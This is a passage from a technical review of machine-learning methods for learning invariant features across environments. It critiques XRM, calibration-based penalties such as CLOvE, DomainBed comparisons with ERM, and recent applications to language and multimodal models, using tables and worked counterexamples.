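Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Environments with XRM*, object that methods such as EIIL need validation data with human group labels to decide when to stop training the reference model, which defeats the purpose of inferring the groups. They report that earlier methods reach 79% accuracy on the worst group in Waterbirds if training stops at exactly the right moment and 68% otherwise.

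The XRM method trains two networks, each on a random half of the data. When one network confidently predicts a different label for an example it has not trained on, XRM often changes the label to that prediction before the other network trains on the example. With two classes, a differing prediction made with 90% confidence replaces the label 80% of the time. Both networks therefore rely increasingly on the easiest feature. XRM chooses the settings that change the most labels, so it needs no group annotations. It then separates the examples that either network gets wrong from those that both get right.

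The table shows worst-group accuracy when GroupDRO trained the final model. In the first column, class labels served as the groups.

| Data set | Class labels | Human group labels | XRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 67.3% | 86.5% | 88.1% |
| CivilComments | 66.6% | 73.8% | 72.2% |
| Colored MNIST | 9.9% | 10.1% | 69.7% |

GroupDRO fails with the supplied groups on Colored MNIST but succeeds with those from XRM, which isolate the pictures whose colour predicts the wrong label. The first column also confirms that class labels are a poor substitute for environments on Waterbirds. On CivilComments, ERM scored 67.2% without group labels, slightly higher than GroupDRO with class labels, so the improvement Creager and colleagues found there may be partly due to a weak baseline.

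XRM removes the need for annotated validation data, but it still uses only inputs and labels, so it must give the same result in both of the cases that Lin and colleagues describe. Since it succeeds when the digit is the invariant feature, it would wrongly discard colour when colour is the invariant feature.

Two methods from 2025 get further information from how the data were collected. *Deceptive Risk Minimization* uses the order of collection to train a representation whose features, within each class, don't appear to a detector to change over time. The detector accumulates evidence of change, and training penalises that evidence. This allows for gradual change with no natural boundary between environments. In one test, the chance that a spurious feature pointed to the wrong label rose steadily from 0 to 30% during training and then jumped to 90%, and accuracy stayed close to the 75% ceiling.

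The method matches features within each class instead of enforcing the Environment Invariance Constraint, so it can reject features that IRM would accept. It also can't remove a feature that never varied in training. In a robot task where the colours of the table and bowl changed only in their blue and green components, a representation that reacted to red would have met the matching requirement.

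*Environment Inference for Learning Generalizable Dynamical System* (2025) assigns each trajectory of a dynamical system to an environment, even when the number of environments is unknown. It chooses the assignment that makes the trajectories easiest to predict, whereas EIIL chooses the one under which its reference model most violates the invariance constraint. A trajectory contains many observations from the same environment, so it provides more evidence about which environment it came from than a single labelled image does.

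Invariant features may be impractical to find even when there is enough information to identify them. Zhou and colleagues construct multi-environment problems that an exhaustive search can solve with a moderate amount of data. But if a certain sparse recovery problem is as hard as they assume, no polynomial-time algorithm can solve these problems reliably.

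## Benchmarks with real shifts: does meeting the constraint bring robustness?

We know which feature a model should use in Colored MNIST and Waterbirds because the spurious feature was added deliberately, but we don't know this for tissue samples from several hospitals or satellite images of several continents. Representations learned from such data also tend to have hundreds of dimensions, too many for the tests described earlier. It is more practical to replace the representation with the model's predicted probability and check whether this single number is calibrated in every environment.

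### Calibration in every environment

Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021), in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, proposed this check. A classifier f that outputs a probability is calibrated in environment e if

$$\mathbb{E}[y \mid f(x)=\alpha,\, e] = \alpha \quad\text{for every value } \alpha \text{ that } f \text{ outputs there.}$$

Suppose a model predicts a 90% chance of illness for some patients at each of two hospitals. If 85% of those patients are ill at one hospital and 95% at the other, the features the model uses probably relate differently to illness at each.

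As with demographic groups, a score that is calibrated in every environment meets the constraint, because the expected label when the score is α is α in all of them. Conversely, a score f(x) that meets the constraint can be calibrated in every environment by replacing each output α with g(α), the expected label when the score is α, which is the same in every environment where α occurs. This replacement can't raise the squared error in any environment.

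We need only a few bins for a single score. With 10,000 held-out examples from each environment, split equally among ten bins, we can estimate the average label in each bin to within about 0.04. The impossibility results still apply to differences within a bin.

The check covers only the score, not the representation it is computed from. Suppose Φ(x) keeps both digit and colour in Colored MNIST, but the final layer ignores colour. The score is then calibrated in every environment after a shared correction, even though Φ violates the constraint. A new final layer trained later on the same features could use colour.

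A calibrated score can also depend on unstable features, such as the sum of two environmental features that met the constraint in training but failed later. And it can use a separate rule for each environment if the input reveals which one it came from, as the printed dates did.

A failed check is more informative. If Φ meets the constraint and w is the best predictor on Φ, the score must be calibrated in every environment. So if no single correction can calibrate the score across all environments, either Φ breaks the constraint or w is not the best predictor on Φ.

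### How many environments are enough

The calibration condition is linear in the data distribution, since it requires the average of (y − α) over examples with score α to be zero. A score that is calibrated in several environments is therefore calibrated in any environment whose distribution is a weighted sum of theirs, even if some weights are negative. In Colored MNIST, the test distribution is 8 times the first training distribution minus 7 times the second, because the colour-flip rates satisfy 8 × 0.2 − 7 × 0.1 = 0.9. Calibration in both training environments therefore guarantees calibration when the colours reverse. Data from a new hospital with its own scanner is unlikely to be a weighted sum of the old hospitals' data, so a score calibrated in the old hospitals may not be calibrated there.

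For other shifts, Wald and colleagues proved two theorems about linear models. The first concerns a setting like that of Rosenfeld and colleagues, with Gaussian features whose means depend on the label. Let t be a weighted sum of the features. In environment e, let m_e be the difference between the average t of the two classes, and v_e the variance of t within a class. Bayes' rule gives

$$\log\frac{P(y=1\mid t,e)}{P(y=0\mid t,e)} = \frac{m_e}{v_e}\,t + \text{constant}.$$

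The constant is the same in every environment because the classes are equally common in each. A classifier based on t can be calibrated in every environment only if m_e/v_e is also the same in all of them, which gives one equation for each environment after the first. With d spurious features and more than 2d environments, these equations force the weights on all spurious features to zero, except in degenerate cases. The earlier theorem of Rosenfeld and colleagues required only that there be more than d environments, but it assumed a simpler noise structure.

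The second theorem covers regression with d_c causes, whose distribution may shift, and d effects. If the number of environments exceeds both d_c + 2 and d, then under mild conditions a calibrated linear regression has the correct weights on the causes and zero weight on the effects. Calibration here applies to the predicted variance as well as the mean. Both theorems assume unlimited data, and Wald and colleagues consider them more a motivation for using calibration than a full justification.

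### A penalty for miscalibration

Their training penalty, CLOvE, adds up a kernel measure of miscalibration over the training environments. For one environment with n examples, the measure is

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}(c_i-p_i)(c_j-p_j)\,k(p_i,p_j),$$

where pᵢ is the probability the model gives to the class it predicts, cᵢ is 1 if that prediction is right and 0 otherwise, and k is large when two confidences are similar. This resembles the kernel tests of residuals, but it needs no extra regressions because the target is already known. The kernel also stops errors at one confidence level from cancelling errors at another, as they can in IRMv1.

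That is enough to solve the two-bit problem on which IRMv1 fails. In each environment, the symmetric predictors with zero IRMv1 penalty form a curve, but only a few isolated ones are calibrated. Only the constant predictor and the one that uses the invariant bit alone are calibrated in both environments.

Wald and colleagues state that the CLOvE penalty is zero only when the classifier is perfectly calibrated in every environment. This is true of its confidence in the predicted class, but not always of its probability for class 1. Suppose a model outputs 0.8 and 0.2 equally often, and the true probabilities of class 1 at those scores are 0.7 and 0.1 in one environment and 0.9 and 0.3 in the other. The model is right 80% of the time in both environments, which matches its confidence of 0.8, so the penalty is zero. But at each score, the expected label differs by 0.2 between the environments.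 A change in how common the classes are tends to produce such differences.

On Colored MNIST, calibration also helps choose between trained networks. Wald and colleagues trained 100 networks each with ERM, IRM and CLOvE and measured them on held-out data from the training environments. Average calibration error correlated at −0.92 with accuracy in the test environment, compared with −0.59 for the IRMv1 penalty. They suggest choosing the network with the lowest calibration error among those above some minimum accuracy, since a constant predictor can also be calibrated. The minimum must be below 75% here, or it would exclude every network that relies on the digit.

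The differences to detect are small. In the hand calculation from the Colored MNIST section, the best predictor fitted to the pooled data has a calibration error of 0.043 in each training environment and 0.64 in the test environment.

### Hospitals, satellite pictures and comments

Wald and colleagues then used WILDS, a collection of data sets with shifts that arise in practice. These include FMoW (satellite pictures labelled by land use), Camelyon17 (tissue samples to check for tumours) and CivilComments (the online comments described earlier). They trained each model in the usual way, then either recalibrated its output or retrained its top layers with CLOvE. To recalibrate, they applied an increasing function to the model's score, choosing the function that minimised the largest squared error across environments.

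| Data set and measure | First trained with | Unchanged | Recalibrated | CLOvE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMoW, accuracy in the worst new region | ERM | 32.6% | 37.2% | 44.2% |
| FMoW, accuracy in the worst new region | IRM | 31.3% | 34.4% | 42.2% |
| Camelyon17, accuracy at a new hospital | ERM | 66.7% | 71.2% | 75.8% |
| Camelyon17, accuracy at a new hospital | IRM | 70.9% | 73.4% | 74.0% |
| CivilComments, average group accuracy | ERM | 63.7% | 79.0% | 80.4% |
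| CivilComments, average group accuracy | IRM | 40.6% | 68.9% | 68.5% |

FMoW gives the clearest result, because the 11.5-point gain over ERM is large compared with the variation between the four runs. On Camelyon17, the unchanged ERM models varied so much that the 9-point gain is only slightly larger than its standard error of about 7.6 points.

The recalibration column makes it harder to attribute the gains to invariance. With two classes, recalibrating with an increasing function can't reverse the order of any two scores, so it can change accuracy only by moving examples across the 50% line. Yet it produced about half of the gain over ERM on Camelyon17 and more than 90% of it on CivilComments. That part of the gain came from a better cut-off, not from removing a spurious feature.

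In PovertyMap, models predict an area's wealth from satellite images. CLOvE does not apply to this task because the labels are real-valued. Recalibration raised the correlation between predicted and true wealth in new countries from 0.735 to 0.815 for models trained with IRM, but only from 0.832 to 0.834 for models trained with ERM.

### An assessment that leaves out the labels

CRIC, the measure that Tang and Liu proposed in 2024, is meant to score any representation for invariance. It rests on the idea that under the constraint, expected labels learned in environment e′ should give the right average label in e once the inputs are reweighted. Let ρ(x) be the density of x in e divided by its density in e′, and define

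$$q(e,e') = \mathbb{E}_{e'}\big[\,\mathbb{E}[y\mid\Phi(x),e']\;\rho(x)\,\big].$$

If Φ meets the constraint, this equals the average label in e. CRIC adds the squared differences over all pairs of environments, then divides the total by the same sum for a representation that keeps the whole input. An invariant representation scores 0, and Tang and Liu assign ERM a score of 1.

Differences of opposite sign can cancel in q, as they did in the residual covariance, so this measure also detects no violation for colour in Colored MNIST.

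A more serious problem is that the estimator replaces the expected labels with the model's predictions. It then compares the weighted average prediction in e′ with the ordinary average in e. Weighting by ρ turns an average over e′ into an average over e for any function, so with the correct ratio and enough data, the two averages agree for every model, invariant or not. A model that always predicts 0.5 passes even if the average label is 0.5 in one environment and 0.7 in the other.

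Tang and Liu found estimated scores below 1 for IRMv1 and risk extrapolation in all four versions of a simulated regression. But every variable in these simulations has mean zero, so q is zero for any linear model and the exact CRIC is zero divided by zero. On five years of US stock data, with each year as an environment, the scores in the test years were 0.364 for IRMv1 and 0.135 for risk extrapolation. Given how the estimator works, these numbers are not evidence that either method met the constraint. Comparing the weighted predictions with the average observed label would at least put the labels back into the calculation, but it would test only whether predictions are right on average in each environment.

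### ERM under equal conditions

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, asked whether methods like IRM beat ERM when all are tuned and tested the same way. Their test suite, DomainBed, had seven image data sets and nine algorithms. They held out each environment in turn for testing and trained on the others. They tried 20 random hyperparameter settings for each algorithm and test environment, and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

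They compared three ways of choosing among the 20 networks. The first uses held-out data from the training environments. The second leaves out one training environment at a time and measures accuracy on it. The third uses data from the test environment, which would not be available in practice, so they present it only as a reference.

| Data used to choose settings | ERM, all data sets | IRM, all data sets | ERM, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
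|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out data from training environments | 67.0% | 66.0% | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Left-out training environment | 63.8% | 62.9% | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Test environment | 68.9% | 69.2% | 58.5% | 70.2% |

No algorithm, including those that match features across environments, beat ERM's average by more than one point under any of the three rules. ERM also beat the best published results on the four data sets where Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz made that comparison, scoring 85.7% against 84.5% on PACS, for example. They attribute this to a larger network, careful tuning and data augmentation, which randomly alters the training pictures. Augmentation can itself remove spurious features. For example, random changes of colour make colour a less reliable cue.

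In 2025, Yoshida and Slavakis compared ERM with IRMv1 and newer variants on four data sets. In Colored MNIST and a similar task with pictures of clothing, the relation between colour and label changes across environments. In PACS the style of the pictures changes, and in VLCS their source changes. The table gives accuracy and calibration error in the test environments, both in percent.

| Data set | ERM accuracy | IRMv1 accuracy | ERM calibration error | IRMv1 calibration error |
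|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 30.9 | 64.7 | 57.9 | 10.4 |
| Coloured clothing | 28.4 | 74.3 | 54.4 | 17.8 |
| PACS | 76.7 | 75.5 | 12.8 | 14.7 |
| VLCS | 57.7 | 58.4 | 22.1 | 22.8 |

IRMv1 did far better than ERM on the two coloured data sets and about as well on PACS and VLCS. Bayesian IRM, a variant designed to resist overfitting, did no better on PACS and VLCS, scoring 76.3% and 56.7% respectively.

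### Why the gains are small

Tuning explains the DomainBed result on Colored MNIST, where IRM leads ERM by 11.7 points with settings chosen on the test environment but has no lead with settings chosen on held-out training data. On the other six data sets, IRM trails ERM by 1.8 points on average even with settings chosen on the test environment, so better tuning rules alone would not have put it ahead.

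An explanation based on the type of shift fits the results better. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that Colored MNIST is the only one of their data sets in which the environment changes the true relation between picture and label. In the others, it mostly changes which pictures occur. If a given picture has the same expected label in every environment, a representation that keeps the whole picture already meets the constraint, and IRM has nothing to remove. Sketches are hard for a model trained on photographs because they look unfamiliar. The constraint can't help with that, because it compares expected labels only where environments overlap.

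*Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model* (Li, 2026) gives an exact model of this difference. The model has one invariant feature and one shortcut, each of which either matches the label or does not. If the invariant feature always matches, regularised logistic regression gives the shortcut some weight, but too little to overrule the invariant feature, so the classifier makes no errors in any environment. If the invariant feature is noisy, the classifier follows the shortcut whenever the shortcut matches the label more often in training than the invariant feature does.

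Even then, a classifier that follows the shortcut does worse than the invariant rule only if the shortcut becomes less reliable than the invariant feature in the new environment. In one of Li's simulations, the invariant feature matches the label 77.5% of the time and the shortcut matches it 90% of the time in training. If the shortcut's reliability falls to 35%, the classifier's error is 65% with enough data. If it falls only to 85%, the error is 15%, lower than the 22.5% from using the invariant feature. Colored MNIST combines heavy label noise with a complete reversal of the shortcut, so it is close to the best case for IRM.

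Photographs with clear labels are closer to the noiseless case, but differ from it because a network may find the background easier to learn than the animal, which is why ERM failed on waterbirds on land. IRM had no consistent advantage over ERM on Terra Incognita, a DomainBed data set of wild animals photographed by cameras at different locations, although the data set should suit IRM for the same reason. IRM scored 47.9% and ERM 47.2% with settings chosen on held-out training data, but ERM led by 1.8 points with settings chosen on the test environment. A shift in the inputs is not enough to explain that result.

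IRMv1 may have failed to enforce the constraint on these benchmarks. The earlier counterexamples make this plausible, and the FMoW results of Wald and colleagues support it, since retraining the top layers with CLOvE raised the accuracy of IRM models by 11 points. However, the newer penalties made little difference on PACS and VLCS, which counts against this explanation. DomainBed can't settle the question because it reports only accuracy. A low score could mean that the model met the constraint and gained nothing from it, or that it never met the constraint. Measuring calibration in each training environment would help to distinguish these cases.

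Having too few environments may also limit IRM. PACS has four environments, which leaves three for training, and by the first theorem of Wald and colleagues, three are enough to rule out only one spurious feature. A shift from photographs to drawings changes many spurious features. These comparisons do not vary the number of environments while holding everything else fixed, so they cannot show how much IRM would gain from additional environments.

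There is little evidence here that labels changed their meaning between environments. If, for example, pathologists at one hospital called a borderline sample a tumour and those at another did not, even a perfect description of the tissue would violate the constraint. On Camelyon17, recalibrating on the training environments improved accuracy at a new hospital, which suggests that at least part of the error came from a poor cut-off and not from the new hospital's own labelling standard. Having the same pathologists relabel samples from every hospital would test this directly.

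### Small samples and unfamiliar environments

Calibration and invariance are harder to establish with little data. Zheng (2026), in *Can Domain Generalization be Guaranteed in Small-Sample Learning?*, approaches the problem through regularisation, which penalises complicated models. For E training environments with N examples each and a loss between 0 and M, the main theorem bounds the increase in average loss from the training data to new environments by

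$$\beta\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2EN}} + 2\sqrt2\,M\,\bar d,$$

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here β limits how much the average loss can change when another environment's data replace one environment's, and d̄ is the average distance between the training and new distributions, measured by the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Stronger regularisation reduces the theorem's limit on β. It has no effect on d̄, and Zheng notes that nothing can be done about this term without data from the new environments.

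The first term is too small as stated. Suppose there are two environments with one example each, and each loss is 0 or 1 with almost equal probability. Replacing one example changes the average loss by at most 1/2, so β = 1/2. The underlying inequality then gives a probability of at most 1.8% that the average loss exceeds its expected value by 1/2, but this happens whenever both losses are 1, which is about a quarter of the time.

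The distance term does not depend on this error, but it is too large to be useful for big shifts. When d̄ is above 0.354, the bound exceeds M and is uninformative. For the training and test environments of Colored MNIST, d̄ is about 0.57, so the bound is at least 1.6M. Yet a rule based on the digit has the same expected loss in all three environments. The bound can't reflect this because its distance term depends only on the data, so it is the same for rules based on the digit and rules based on the colour. A tighter guarantee has to use the particular way environments differ, as the theorems on calibration do.

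### Language and multimodal models

Researchers have also begun to use invariance penalties in much larger models. In *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation*, Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026) trained LLaMA-2-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, to imitate the written reasoning of a stronger model. Their environments are four subject areas (mathematics, medicine, law and science), and each problem has a version in every area with the same logical structure.

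The paper uses IRM and risk extrapolation as baselines for its own method, which weakens training updates that conflict across the four versions. The table gives accuracy on problems outside the training distribution.

| Benchmark | ERM | IRM | Risk extrapolation | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARB | 65.1% | 69.1% | 69.8% | 79.4% |
| LogiQA 2.0 | 61.2% | 64.3% | 64.9% | 74.8% |
| ReClor | 70.3% | 72.7% | 73.1% | 82.1% |
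| MATH, across subjects | 58.4% | 60.8% | 61.3% | 71.6% |

IRM gained 3.0 points on average, but it also gained about 1.8 points on problems from the training distribution, so more than half of its improvement may be unrelated to robustness to a shift. The new method's results also depend heavily on the rewritten problems. When Cheng and colleagues trained on all four versions and simply averaged the updates, accuracy on ARB reached 75.1%, which accounts for 10 of the 14.3 points by which the full method beat ERM.

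They did measure a form of invariance: how much the model's internal features vary between the four versions of a problem. The score was 0.142 for ERM, 0.104 for IRM and 0.031 for the new method. But this measure is closer to feature matching than to the Environment Invariance Constraint, because it doesn't use the correct answers. A model with identical features for every problem would score 0, and dividing all the features by ten would cut the score a hundredfold without changing what they encode. LogiQA and ReClor are multiple-choice tests, so comparing the model's confidence with its accuracy in each subject area would have been a more direct check of the constraint.

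In *Generalizable Multimodal Large Language Model Editing via Invariant Trajectory Learning*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a penalty related to IRMv1 to edit individual facts in models that take pictures and text. An edit should carry over to reworded questions and similar pictures without changing unrelated answers. Their method, ODEdit, adds the penalty to an existing editing method, along with a term that matches the model's features for original and reworded prompts.

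On a visual question-answering task, adding ODEdit to an editor called UniKE raised success on the edited questions from 94.3% to 96.6%, and on related questions from 87.2% to 89.3%. Without the feature-matching term, success on related questions was 86.6%, lower than with UniKE alone, so the gain there depended on matching features and the invariance penalty was not enough to produce it. Su and colleagues also plotted the features of original and reworded prompts and found that they overlapped more with ODEdit. They did not test whether the same features, or the same confidence, implied the same chance of a correct answer across types of prompt.
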